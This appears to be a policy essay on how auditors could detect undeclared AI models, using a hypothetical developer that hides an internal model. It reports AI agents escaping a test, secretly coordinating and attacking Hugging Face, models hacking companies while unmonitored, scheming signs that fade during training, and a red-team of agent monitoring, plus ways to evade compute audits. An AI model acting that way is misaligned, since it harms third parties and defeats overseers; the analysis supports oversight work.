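Weaker internal safeguards have already caused trouble. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models hacked three companies during tests while running without the monitoring used on public versions. OpenAI said it had intentionally left safeguards off in the test that its models escaped. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters that published evaluations may not have represented how companies used the models. Chan did not tie this to a particular case. Developers sometimes have good reason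 to switch safeguards off, since they need to learn what a model can do without them. But the companies' own accounts show that a test of the public version can miss the conditions in which a model does harm.

An evaluator who tested Lark 4 would learn almost nothing about Larkfield's computing. Cloud bills, leases, electricity contracts and the subsidiary's accounts would expose the undeclared clusters. The rented cluster could perform about 6 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, more than enough to train Lark Mini and still below the states' threshold. The state laws count the computing used to train a model, including later fine-tuning, but do not require a company to list the machines it owns or rents. If Larkfield had trained a model in stages at several sites, an outsider who knew about only one cluster could not check the total computing used.

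A published breakdown of a company's computing might not reveal undeclared development. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic concedes that the world cannot see what is happening inside AI developers, and it publishes figures on how it allocates its computing. If Larkfield published similar figures but left out the rented cluster, its percentages would still add up to 100. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose a log of every job and the chip-hours it used, which an auditor could compare with the company's total capacity.

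Even a complete list from Larkfield would leave out other developers. Suppose some of its researchers leave to found a start-up, which raises $1 billion and trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP before it has any customers. At $2 per chip-hour, the training would cost about $280 million. The start-up would be a frontier developer under California's law, but without $500 million in revenue it would not have to summarise its internal risks. If it never released the model, it would not have to produce a release report either. The White House Accord, which has only six signatories, would not cover it. Larkfield's records would not reveal the start-up's model, so investigators would need to check chip sales or cloud providers' customer records, or talk to the start-up's staff.

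### What a computing threshold misses

Computing thresholds are a convenient trigger because developers can estimate how much computing a model will use before training ends, and the threshold can be applied without agreement on which skills are dangerous. But a threshold works only if dangerous models usually exceed it.

That assumption looks weaker since Kaplan (2026) revealed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. Kaplan added that outsiders had typically overestimated how much computing the company used for training.

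Under the state laws, a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations is not a frontier model, however capable it is. A developer that has trained one model above this threshold remains covered, but does not have to publish a release report on a smaller one. Critics had already raised this problem with SB 1047, a stricter California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. They argued that a fixed threshold could capture routine work while missing smaller models that developers had trained more efficiently (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

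The high outside estimates also create a problem for regulators. If regulators cannot reliably estimate how much computing a model's training used, they have to trust the developer's figure to decide whether a duty applies. In the forum thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov halved his estimate that one group of Claude models took about 50,000 H100s to train after Anthropic's disclosure. Investigators who made the same mistake might look for a hidden project larger than the real one and overlook a data centre they thought was too small.

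The thread's author called the disclosure "really bad news" for international agreements that rely on monitoring computing power. Nesov was less pessimistic, noting that Kaplan's statement covers only most of the year's models, so the strongest may have used more than 10^26 operations. Nesov also roughly estimated that if an earlier top model had taken 3 × 10^26 operations, and better methods had since made training three times as efficient, matching it would still take 10^26. That would require about 32,000 H100s running for 90 days at 40% of full speed, which would be hard to hide. But if efficiency tripled again, fewer than 11,000 would be enough.

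Training one model on another's answers, as Larkfield did with Lark Mini, can weaken a threshold further. The smaller model gains some of the larger one's skill with a fraction of the computing. If only the operations used to train the smaller model count toward the threshold, much of the computing behind that skill is left out. A regulator could also count the computing used to produce the training data, but would then need to know that the larger model existed.

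Lowering the threshold would cover more models. The EU's threshold is ten times lower than the states', and the Commission can designate models below it whose capabilities justify this. But each reduction brings in more routine projects, and the threshold would have to keep falling as methods improved. California's technology department must review developments relevant to the law by 1 January 2027 and every year after, which gives lawmakers a regular occasion to reconsider the threshold.

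Developers have also discussed limits based on performance. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using pretraining loss, which measures how poorly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so a lower loss is better. A loss limit would also apply to a model trained efficiently enough to stay under a computing threshold. But Kaplan points out that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to solve problems and write code. A regulator would also need to know that a model existed before asking for its loss.

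### The case for a narrow scope

Testing everything would take a long time. At three weeks each, one team would need more than two years to test Lark 4's 40 earlier checkpoints, and Larkfield would have stopped using most of them by then. Small companies would find such demands especially hard to meet. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee added a $100 million revenue threshold to the SB 53 bill to avoid overburdening start-ups, and the final law raised it to $500 million. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* says only a few companies and models may currently meet the states' thresholds, so regulators can concentrate on them.

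Developers also have good commercial and safety reasons to keep some information secret. Anthropic told METR that its redactions aimed to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". A leaked training method could help a less careful company build a dangerous model. Brundage and colleagues accept that many details should stay confidential, but suggest that a few auditors could examine the most sensitive material on the company's premises.

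Released products are a sensible place to start, because millions of people may use them and a company cannot easily reverse the harm. A checkpoint that nobody runs is much less dangerous unless someone steals it. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) supports starting with transparency because AI changes too fast for detailed rules. The case for starting with released products is much weaker for a model like Lark 5, which hundreds of employees use every day, often with access to the company's code and computers.

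Some opposition to wider checks is commercial. SB 1047 would have required annual independent audits, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, but the law that replaced it does not require them. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), New York legislator Alex Bores accuses OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory audits in several states. OpenAI says it is working on safeguards that governments do not yet require, including a policy for publicly reporting serious incidents.

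Cost and secrecy are good reasons to limit how many models evaluators test in depth, but weaker reasons to limit how many a company lists. Larkfield could give an auditor one line on each model its staff use, stating how much computing went into it, how many people use it and what safeguards it has, without revealing how it was trained. The auditor could then choose which models to test. Larkfield might still leave Lark 5 off the list, so the auditor would also need access to the company's records or to people who knew about the model.

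## Evaluators and whistleblowers inside the developer

An evaluator could learn about Lark 5 from Larkfield's records, or from any of the 900 employees who use it. Few evaluators have had this kind of access. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outsiders work inside their offices, mostly to examine safeguards and incidents. The same arrangement could help evaluators check whether a developer has told them about all its models.

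### Levels of access

Auditors usually describe access by how much of a model they can see. Black-box access lets an evaluator send prompts and read the answers. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model gave to each word. White-box access gives full access to the model, including its weights and activations (the intermediate values it computes while producing an answer). "Outside-the-box" access covers what surrounds the model, such as training data, code, logs and internal documents.

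| Level | What an evaluator of Lark 4 gets | Chance of learning about Lark 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Answers to prompts | Very low, unless an answer happens to mention it |
| Grey-box | Answers, word probabilities and perhaps some activations | Very low |
| White-box | All of Lark 4's weights and activations | Low, since these describe only Lark 4 |
| Outside-the-box | Data, code, logs and documents | Good, if the records cover the whole company |

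Black-box, grey-box and white-box access all concern a model the developer has already handed over. An evaluator with the full weights of Lark Mini might suspect that it had learned from a larger model, but the weights do not record where the training data came from. The data files might show this if Larkfield's engineers had labelled them as Lark 5's answers.

Outside-the-box access can be too narrow as well. If Larkfield hands over every document about Lark 4 and nothing else, the evaluator will understand Lark 4 much better and still not know about Lark 5. To find an undeclared model, evaluators need records beyond those the developer selected to describe its declared models.

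### What deeper access bought in experiments

Goyal and colleagues measured how much access, data and compute each help an auditor who already has a model to examine. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied how much of the target model each auditor could see (access), how many queries it could make (data) and how large the auditor itself was (compute).

In the fairness task, the auditor estimated the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups. The researchers built 1,650 small models for this task, with gaps of different sizes. For all but the smallest auditors, more queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while seeing inside the model cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so an auditor mainly needs more outputs to estimate it.

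In the manipulation task, a dishonest developer answered some queries with the model's response to a different input. The researchers scored auditors on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Auditors who saw only the model's yes-or-no predictions scored about 0.5, however many queries they made. Giving auditors access to the numerical score behind each prediction and to the model's internal layers raised the average to about 0.69. A developer that secretly sends some test prompts to another model poses a similar problem, and the result suggests that evaluators who see only final answers may be unable to detect the switch.

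The lie-detection task used four publicly available language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. An auditor with 3,000 transcripts but no view of the model's internal layers scored 0.90. With access to one internal layer, an auditor scored 0.92 using 100 transcripts and 0.98 using 3,000. These auditors had learned to recognise one kind of lie. On new kinds, even auditors with the most data and full access averaged only 0.67, and deeper access lowered their scores for some lies.

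All three tasks start from a known model, so none of these gains would help an auditor who has never heard of Lark 5. Goyal and colleagues suggest extending their method to other resources, including documents and logs. An experiment that gave auditors a company's records, with one model missing from the official list, would come closer to measuring what auditors need to find an omitted model.

### How an embedded assessment works

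Developers are reluctant to send their logs, code and internal messages to an outside organisation, whose security may be weaker than their own. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes one alternative, in which independent evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually while working in its offices. The evaluators might use company laptops and leave all copies on the premises.

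The paper examines seven questions that a developer and an evaluator need to settle. The table lists the paper's recommendations and what a search for omitted models would also require.

| Question | Recommendation | Extra requirement for finding omitted models |
|---|---|---|
| What can evaluators examine? | At least the monitoring of internal AI agents, the limits on those agents, and whether models behave as intended | The full list of models and computing |
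| How do they gather information? | From systems, staff and documents, with the access of comparable internal staff | Finance and infrastructure records |
| How long do they stay? | Continuously | Nothing further |
| When do they investigate? | All the time, with targeted work after serious incidents or major changes | Checks that the developer cannot predict |
| On what terms? | Agreed rules on access, security, independence and legal protection | A right to follow leads outside the original scope |
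| What do they publish? | A detailed report at least every three months, with narrow redactions | A list of the records they asked for and did not get |
| Who hears about serious problems? | A senior safety employee, then the board | A regulator, if the developer has concealed a model |

Some regulators in other industries keep staff on site continuously. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear power plant, and a banking regulator keeps examiners inside the largest American banks. An evaluator who stays at an AI developer for a year could notice a new project starting, staff moving to it and chips becoming busy. An evaluator who visits for three weeks has to reconstruct these changes from records.

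Two of the recommendations would leave large gaps in a search for undeclared work. The minimum scope covers agents and models that evaluators know about, and does not include checking the company's list of models. Charnock and colleagues present this scope as a starting point. They say embedded evaluators could later verify future agreements to limit the pace of AI development, including limits on training compute.

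The other gap comes from giving evaluators the same access as the company's own risk-assessment staff. That is generous by current standards, and it would probably reveal a model like Lark 5 that hundreds of people use. But executives who wanted to hide a project from outsiders might hide it from the risk-assessment staff too, and evaluators would then have the same incomplete view.

### The pilots at Anthropic and OpenAI

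In the first embedded assessment of this kind, in March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents (models that carry out tasks with little supervision). The tester found several weaknesses that Anthropic had not known about, and the company fixed one in less than a day. Charnock and colleagues take this as evidence that outsiders can do useful work inside a developer. However, the tester was examining a system that Anthropic had disclosed, not looking for undisclosed ones.

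The second assessment followed an accident in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke out of the test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI did not know at the time that its agents were doing this, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

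About 95% of the agents involved ran on a single unreleased model. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes it as an internal research prototype "not intended for release". The model harmed another company, but tests that developers arrange only before a release would never have covered it.

OpenAI invited two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to study how the agents had behaved. They worked in its offices for six days, on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated and locked away. They could request data but not take it directly from OpenAI's systems, and they spoke in depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

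The agreed scope left out earlier incidents during training, the agents' later breach of OpenAI's own systems, and the company's plans to prevent a repeat. It also excluded whether the prototype had contributed to public products, for example by generating their training data, a question that matters for undeclared models. OpenAI may have had good reasons to keep the work narrow during an emergency, but the investigators' findings cover one incident and provide little information about what other models OpenAI was running.

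The investigators checked whether their evidence was complete. For their first two visits, OpenAI gave them about 285 transcripts of agents' work, which it had selected by searching for signs of the attack. When they reported gaps in this set, OpenAI invited them back and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. The investigators then sampled 100 random messages from the agents' message board and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. From this, METR concluded that the agents in its data had written well over 95% of the relevant messages.

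This worked because the message board was a separate record of the same events. If missing agents had written 5% of the messages, a random sample of 100 would have had only a 0.6% chance of including none of them (0.95^100 ≈ 0.006). But the sample could only reveal agents that had posted on that board. The investigators knew that agents had also communicated elsewhere, and they relied partly on OpenAI's estimate of how much.

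For METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also answered a detailed questionnaire about their models' capabilities, their internal use of AI and their monitoring. According to Charnock and colleagues, the answers included information not in public documents, and METR did not need the companies' approval to publish its report. But a company that wanted to hide a model could leave it out of its answers.

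### Comparing a developer's records

No pilot has yet tested a developer's whole list of models, but an embedded evaluator could do so using methods familiar to financial auditors. Larkfield would first sign a dated list of every model that is above an agreed size or regularly used by its staff. The evaluator would keep a copy so that Larkfield could not add Lark 5 unnoticed once questions began. The evaluator would then compare the list with records that other departments keep for their own purposes.

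| Record | What it might reveal at Larkfield | How Larkfield might defeat the check |
|---|---|---|
| Job-scheduler logs, which show the work assigned to each chip | Long training jobs for Lark 5 | Label the jobs as work on Lark 4 |
| Stored checkpoints | Weights that match no model on the list | Move the files to storage the evaluator does not know about |
| Cloud bills and leases | The rented cluster abroad | Have a partner pay the bill |
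| Access lists | 900 employees with permission to use an unlisted model | Restrict the model to a few people under a vague project name |

The evaluator should compare the list with the records in both directions. They would check that every declared model has matching jobs, files and users, which tests whether the list is correct. They would also check that every large job, set of weights and group of users belongs to a declared model. Only this second check can reveal that Lark 5 is missing from the list.

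Larkfield's scheduler may record far more jobs than anyone could examine, so the evaluator has to sample them, and the sampling method affects what the evaluator is likely to find. Suppose the log lists 20,000 jobs, of which 40 trained Lark 5. If the evaluator picks 50 jobs at random, the chance of including at least one of the 40 is 1 − 0.998^50, or about 10%. But training jobs are large, and those 40 might account for 10% of all the chip-hours. If the evaluator instead picks 50 chip-hours at random and looks up the job behind each, the chance rises to 1 − 0.9^50, or about 99.5%.

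A job's label may be false, so for each selected job, the evaluator would need to open the code, see which checkpoint the job started from and which it saved, and match both to the list. A job labelled "Lark 4 experiment" that saved a model three times the size of Lark 4 would need an explanation.

The evaluator should choose the sample after Larkfield has finalized its list, and ask for the files the same day. Charnock and colleagues warn that a predictable schedule gives a developer time to curate documents or influence what staff do, much as Iraq could plan around inspectors who came every April and November. Surprise visits are awkward because the developer must first vet the visitors and prepare laptops and supervision. An evaluator who already works in the building can make an unexpected request without these preparations.

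Interviews can show which records to ask for. The evaluator could choose employees from the staff directory and question them separately, without a manager in the room. The most useful questions are factual and have answers that are easy to compare. The evaluator could ask an engineer which model they used for coding last week, someone in infrastructure what the largest jobs of the past month were, and someone in finance which cloud companies Larkfield pays. Employees who had agreed to conceal Lark 5 would have to give consistent answers to questions they had not seen in advance, and anyone who had not agreed to conceal it might mention it.

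People may be more guarded with an evaluator present, and some will move sensitive conversations elsewhere. Others may disclose more in an informal chat than they would in a formal interview. Charnock and colleagues list such disclosures among developers' concerns, because evaluators may hear confidential information unrelated to safety. But hearing them is one of the main advantages of working on site when evaluators are looking for undeclared models.

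The evaluator should also record the date of every refusal, the request, Larkfield's reason and anything it offered instead. A single refusal proves little, since the file might contain personal data or a customer's secrets, but twenty refusals about the same cluster would be a reason to examine it more closely. Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers grant requests for relevant information by default and explain any denial to the evaluator, which would make such a pattern easier to see.

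Records kept in good faith also have gaps. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR estimated that its transcripts contained a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. Some of the rest was missing because resets had erased it. METR has found that developers differ in how thoroughly they track internal use of computing. If a tenth of Larkfield's records are missing for innocent reasons, an evaluator cannot treat every gap as concealment, yet the missing records could include those of a small hidden project. Evaluators can check whether the gaps are concentrated in one cluster or team, because random failures should affect all projects.

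Evaluators may also have more material than they can read. The investigators at OpenAI had more than 1,000 very long transcripts to examine, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, using about $400,000 worth of computing that OpenAI provided free. The agents made mistakes, and most of them ran on a model that had taken part in the attack. METR saw no sign that the agents had lied about what they read, but was not confident that it would have noticed. An evaluator who uses Larkfield's own models to search Larkfield's records takes a similar risk, and should at least repeat part of the search with another company's model.

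All these records come from Larkfield, whose departments could coordinate to falsify them. To confirm that the scheduler covers every chip, the evaluator would also need physical evidence, such as measurements of power and network traffic.

### Assessments during training

Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, has proposed assessing models while developers are still training them. In these training-run assessments, evaluators test a series of checkpoints as well as the finished model and look for changes in behaviour between them.

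Behavior that appeared earlier in training may not be visible in the final checkpoint. Charnock and colleagues cite Apollo's finding that signs of scheming, in which a model appears to follow instructions while covertly pursuing another goal, can increase during training and then disappear. The model may have stopped scheming, or it may have learned to reason about it in a way that looks innocent. During one stage of training for OpenAI's o3, the share of cases in which the model mentioned that it might be under evaluation rose from 2% to more than 20%. An evaluator with a series of checkpoints can see when such a change began and examine the training data from that period.

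Apollo suggests starting with tests that evaluators write and developers run on their own checkpoints. Evaluators could later query the checkpoints directly, and eventually inspect samples of the training tasks. The tests can run alongside training, so they need not delay a release. Developers may accept sampling more readily than full access, since training tasks are most valuable to a competitor in bulk.

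OpenAI plans to let outside groups test models during training, according to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026). At Larkfield, such testing would let evaluators see some of Lark 4's 40 earlier checkpoints. It could also cover a model like Lark 5 that the company does not plan to release, because the assessment would begin when training begins.

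A training-run assessment still depends on the developer to announce the run. Larkfield could invite Apollo to follow Lark 4 and say nothing about Lark 5. If its own staff ran the tests, it could also choose which checkpoints to include. The assessment would be more useful for checking whether Larkfield had declared all its runs if the company had to register every large training run on the day the run started. Evaluators could then search the job logs for unregistered runs.

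### What employees know and can report

Employees can reveal an omission even when evaluators have no access. How likely they are to know about it depends on the project. At Larkfield, 900 people use Lark 5, and a smaller group trained it. Someone in finance pays for the rented cluster, and a few engineers keep it running. Most of these people know only some of the facts.

Many employees will also not know that anything is wrong. An engineer who uses Lark 5 every day may assume that the evaluators know about it. Employees can recognise an omission only if they can see what the company declared. Larkfield could therefore post its list of declared models where all staff can read it, and give them a way to report errors directly to the evaluator. This would take little effort, and would catch models that Larkfield had forgotten to declare as well as those it had concealed.

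Legal protection for people who report such things is patchy. California's SB 53 forbids AI developers to retaliate against certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53. These employees can report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, or colleagues with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to the person who used it.

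These protections are poorly suited to employees who report undeclared models. They cover employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an accountant who notices payments for an unknown cluster may not be protected. A separate California law protects employees generally when they report suspected lawbreaking to the government. But keeping Lark 5 off an evaluator's list may not be illegal, because the release report is due only when a company deploys a model. The accountant would have a stronger case if Larkfield had made a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk, which SB 53 prohibits.

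The EU's whistleblower directive protects a wider group, including contractors and former employees as well as current staff, and the AI Act applies it to reports of breaches of the Act. This protection helps if a company has failed to notify the European Commission of a model, but much less if no rule required the company to do so. A clear duty to declare internal models would also strengthen whistleblower protection, because failing to declare one would be a breach that employees could report with legal protection.

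Embedded evaluators need their own protection because they are not the developer's employees and will usually have signed confidentiality agreements. Charnock and colleagues recommend that these agreements allow evaluators to take serious concerns to the authorities without retaliation from the developer or the evaluators' own organisation. An evaluation company that hopes for more work from Larkfield might object to a leak nearly as strongly as Larkfield would.

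Employees also have financial reasons not to speak out. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and put their vested shares at risk if they refused. It dropped the practice after the news site Vox reported on it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the penalties it collects in large cases, but SB 53 offers no such reward. If it did, 30% of the law's maximum penalty of $1 million would be $300,000, and an employee with shares in a company seeking a trillion-dollar valuation could lose far more than that.

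The more people know about a project, the more likely it is that someone will report it. If each person independently has a 2% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one of n people does so is 1 − 0.98^n, which is about 64% for 50 people and 18% for ten. A company that wanted to keep the project secret would also choose those ten people carefully. If loyalty, money or fear lowered each person's chance of reporting to 0.2%, the chance that any of the ten did so would fall to about 2%.

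The real chance could be lower still, because people in a small team do not decide independently. They may all believe that their work is necessary, or that a report would help a more reckless competitor. Each also knows that an anonymous channel would give little protection, because only nine other people could have supplied the information.

Secret AI projects may need fewer people in future. Developers expect AI systems to take over more of their research, as Charnock and colleagues note. A project that once needed 50 engineers might then need only ten. Somebody would still have to buy or rent the chips and supply the power, so the people most likely to notice the project might work for a cloud company or an electricity supplier.

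Staff at AI companies do share inside information, as Mills's account of unreleased models suggests. But SB 53 does not protect disclosures to journalists, and a news story rarely gives an evaluator enough to verify. A tip is most useful when an evaluator can act on it. For example, if a Larkfield engineer names the rented cluster, the evaluator can request its bills and job logs the same day, without the engineer having to prove anything. The evaluator should request several other records at the same time so that Larkfield cannot identify the engineer.

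### Trade secrets and control over publication

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has promised a team of embedded evaluators ongoing access, with desks, company laptops and permissions similar to those of internal risk staff. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar commitment, and Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support for the idea. Negotiations over what evaluators may do and publish have been more difficult.

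Developers worry most about trade secrets. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two people familiar with the talks who said the companies feared that embedded evaluators could carry secrets to competitors. The two sides were discussing whether company employees should watch the evaluators at work and whether to bar evaluators from working at two developers at once.

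Other industries have managed similar risks. In American patent cases, experts may read an opponent's source code on a secured computer but not take a copy. Certain senior bank examiners must wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they supervised. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators under strict rules could pose less risk than the developer's own employees, who may be able to move straight to a competitor. Their argument is a strong reply to the fear of leaks if evaluation organisations can still recruit people on those terms.

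Some of the proposed safeguards would make it much harder to find undeclared work. Charnock and colleagues suggest keeping evaluators physically apart from operations that are irrelevant to the assessment. They cite the precedent of nuclear inspectors, whose access is restricted to agreed "strategic points". Those restrictions kept inspectors out of the undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha, which should worry anyone concerned with completeness. If Larkfield escorts an evaluator from the lift to the Lark 4 team and back, the evaluator will not meet anyone who works on Lark 5.

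Limiting what evaluators can take away would hinder their work less than limiting what they can see. If Larkfield let an evaluator read every job record in a locked room but forbade copying, the evaluator could still establish whether the list of models was complete.

Developers also fear legal trouble, because an evaluator's notes may become evidence in a lawsuit. A federal court, for example, ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. While assessments remain voluntary, a company can avoid this risk by refusing them. Charnock and colleagues suggest ways to reduce the risk, such as asking courts to keep documents confidential, but accept that developers will have to bear much of it. A legal duty to host evaluators, similar to the audit requirement in Illinois, would at least expose competing companies to the same risk.

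The sharpest disagreement has been over what evaluators can publish. In September 2026 Amodei said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and a few days later OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". But people who spoke to Reuters said both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. According to Stan, the companies were still seeking it on 5 October, but by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved past the issue.

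Both companies dispute parts of this account. As Stan reports, Anthropic said evaluators it has worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish. Firms new to the work must submit their reports for its approval until they are familiar with its models. OpenAI denied seeking a veto over entire reports. It usually cuts confidential details and lets evaluators tell readers if the cuts were large.

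Anthropic's right of approval is hard to reconcile with Amodei's promise. A new firm probably needs help to avoid factual errors, but Anthropic could correct those without a veto. Anthropic is also paying its first embedded evaluator, Faculty, an AI company owned by Accenture. Payment alone does not discredit the results, since companies pay their financial auditors too. But an evaluator that depends on one developer for both its fee and its permission to publish has strong reasons to avoid unwelcome findings.

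METR takes no payment for such assessments, though it accepts free computing. It has still felt some of this pressure. In its report on the OpenAI incident, METR acknowledged, as few evaluators do, that it relies on good relationships with companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting investigators again. It said these concerns had affected its judgement during drafting and redaction, but it stood by its conclusions.

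Redactions are difficult to judge because the same fact can matter to both safety and competition. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that this overlap can lead to arguments. For example, competitors and anyone relying on an audit of the company would both want to know that an unannounced model exists. Under the terms of the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond a general description of the assignment. If the investigators had found another undisclosed model, OpenAI could have removed it from the report, and METR could have told readers only that something important was missing.

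A developer and an evaluator could agree on a narrower rule before work begins. The evaluator would always be free to publish whether the developer's list of models matched its records, how many unlisted models it found, and which kinds of records the developer refused to provide. The developer could still redact the models' names, abilities and training methods. Some agreements might instead include an exit clause, which Charnock and colleagues discuss as a way to persuade hesitant companies to take part. The clause would let a developer block the findings as long as the public learned that an assessment had taken place, but a company hiding a model would be the most likely to use it.

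## Accounting for all computing in declared data centres

Larkfield could train Lark 5 in a data centre that its evaluators know about. It might log 90 days for a Lark 4 training run that took only 70, and use the other 20 days of chip time for Lark 5. It could also report working chips as idle, or list a job that never ran. Larkfield has declared the building and the chips, so an inspector who counted every server would find nothing wrong.

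Compute accounting can expose the hidden job by comparing the work the chips did with the jobs the developer declared.

### Capacity, declared jobs and the difference

The basic formula is:

compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 H100s, each with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second. At 40% utilisation for 90 days (7.776 million seconds), they perform:

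100,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 7.776 × 10^6 ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP

If the declared jobs explain only 95% of about 3 × 10^26 FLOP of computing, the unexplained 5% is about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is enough to train a model above the EU's reporting threshold.

The auditor can count chips and days fairly reliably, but utilisation is much harder to establish. Baker and colleagues report that it ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the job, the hardware and the quality of the software. If the auditor assumes 40% and the chips really average 42%, the error is also about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is enough to conceal the hidden job. If they average 50%, the developer could finish the declared work in 72 days and use the other 18 for another 7.7 × 10^25 FLOP.

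As with material unaccounted for (MUF) at large nuclear plants, the same percentage error conceals more computing at a larger site. With a million chips, an error of two percentage points would conceal 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above the threshold in the American state laws.

Baker and colleagues describe three ways to deal with this uncertainty. The simplest is to assume that every declared job ran about as efficiently as possible. The data centre in the example had 216 million chip-hours available. If 50% is the highest achievable utilisation, the declared 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP needed only 173 million of them, and the developer has to explain the other 43 million. This catches a developer who secretly runs at 50%, but it also casts suspicion on an honest one whose software reaches only 40%. Baker and colleagues suggest that auditors could help honest developers improve their software, which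 would also cut their electricity bills.

Auditors could instead estimate the number of operations from the chips' power use, but the energy needed for each operation varies with the type of calculation, the amount of data moving to and from memory, and the temperature. Training software also often repeats calculations to avoid storing their results, so the chips do more work than training strictly requires. Auditors would have to limit how much repetition a developer could claim.

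The remaining option is to check whether the pattern of power use over time matches the declared jobs, and to count an hour of chip time as explained only if it does.

All three methods assume that the declared jobs took place, but a developer could fill the gap with invented jobs or declare the same job twice. The auditor therefore needs evidence about the jobs as well as the chips. The table lists five sources, roughly from the cheapest to the most intrusive.

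| Check | What goes in | What comes out | Whom or what the auditor must trust | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing and allocation logs | Records of customers, chips and hours | Estimated FLOP for each customer | The cloud provider | Could start within about a year |
| Power metering | Electrical readings | An alarm when the pattern suggests training or undeclared work | The meter and any baseline recording | Simulations and tests on single chips |
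| Network taps | Data moving through cables | Fingerprints to compare with stored data | The auditor's own equipment and the site's physical security | Detailed designs |
| Re-running declared jobs | Checkpoints, data and code | A match or a mismatch | A secure computer cluster | Limited experiments |
| Security features on the chip | The chip's own record of its work | Signed certificates for each job | The chip's designer and manufacturer | Early versions, probably breakable |

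### Billing and allocation logs

Cloud companies already record which customers used which chips, and for how long, for billing. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) proposes using these records to check compliance with possible US limits on how much computing foreign providers may sell to certain customers. The provider would apply the formula above to each customer's jobs, compare the total with the hours it had billed, and report the results twice a year to the US Bureau of Industry and Security or an accredited auditor.

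A provider that has not measured utilisation could use a default figure, but this can produce a serious error near a threshold. If the default is 40% and a customer achieves 50%, a reported total of 9 × 10^25 FLOP should be about 1.1 × 10^26. A customer could also divide its work among several providers, so Avellar and Grunewald recommend that providers share information, as banks do to detect fraud.

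They rate these audits as moderately effective because a sophisticated violator could evade them, and they acknowledge that companies can falsify records. The audits should work best when the provider is independent of the developer. The company that rents Larkfield a cluster wants to be paid for every hour, so it has good reason to keep accurate billing records. That incentive is missing in Larkfield's own data centre, where Larkfield is both provider and customer.

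### Power meters outside the operator's control

A power meter gives the auditor evidence besides the operator's own records. When many chips train a model together, their power use rises while they calculate and falls while they exchange results, in a cycle that repeats about once a second. Power use during inference, when a model answers users' requests, has no such regular cycle because requests constantly join and leave the queue.

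Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether a meter for a whole facility could pick out this rhythm. They simulated data centres that had declared inference as their main job, and replaced that job with training in half of the cases. The rhythm drifts as chips overheat or network links slow down, so they adapted a method from sonar that follows a moving tone. It divides five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames and measures how strongly each frequency stands out in each one. It then finds the path through the frames with the highest score:

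score = (total signal strength along the path − penalty for changes in frequency) ÷ number of frames

A training run scores highly because its signal stays strong and its frequency changes slowly. Random fluctuations from inference may be strong in one frame, but they rarely form a continuous path.

With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the method detected at least 96% of training runs that the operator did not try to disguise. When the rhythm drifted only moderately, it detected all of them, while the detection rate of a simpler test that looked for a fixed frequency fell from 98% to 23%. The meter needs to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second, so an hourly reading or a monthly bill would not work.

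Kimpson and colleagues then tried eight ways of disguising training, across 46 settings. In 43 of those settings, the method still detected training in at least 95% of the five-minute recordings. Only a highly irregular training schedule hid training in most recordings, and the most effective version hid it in 73%.

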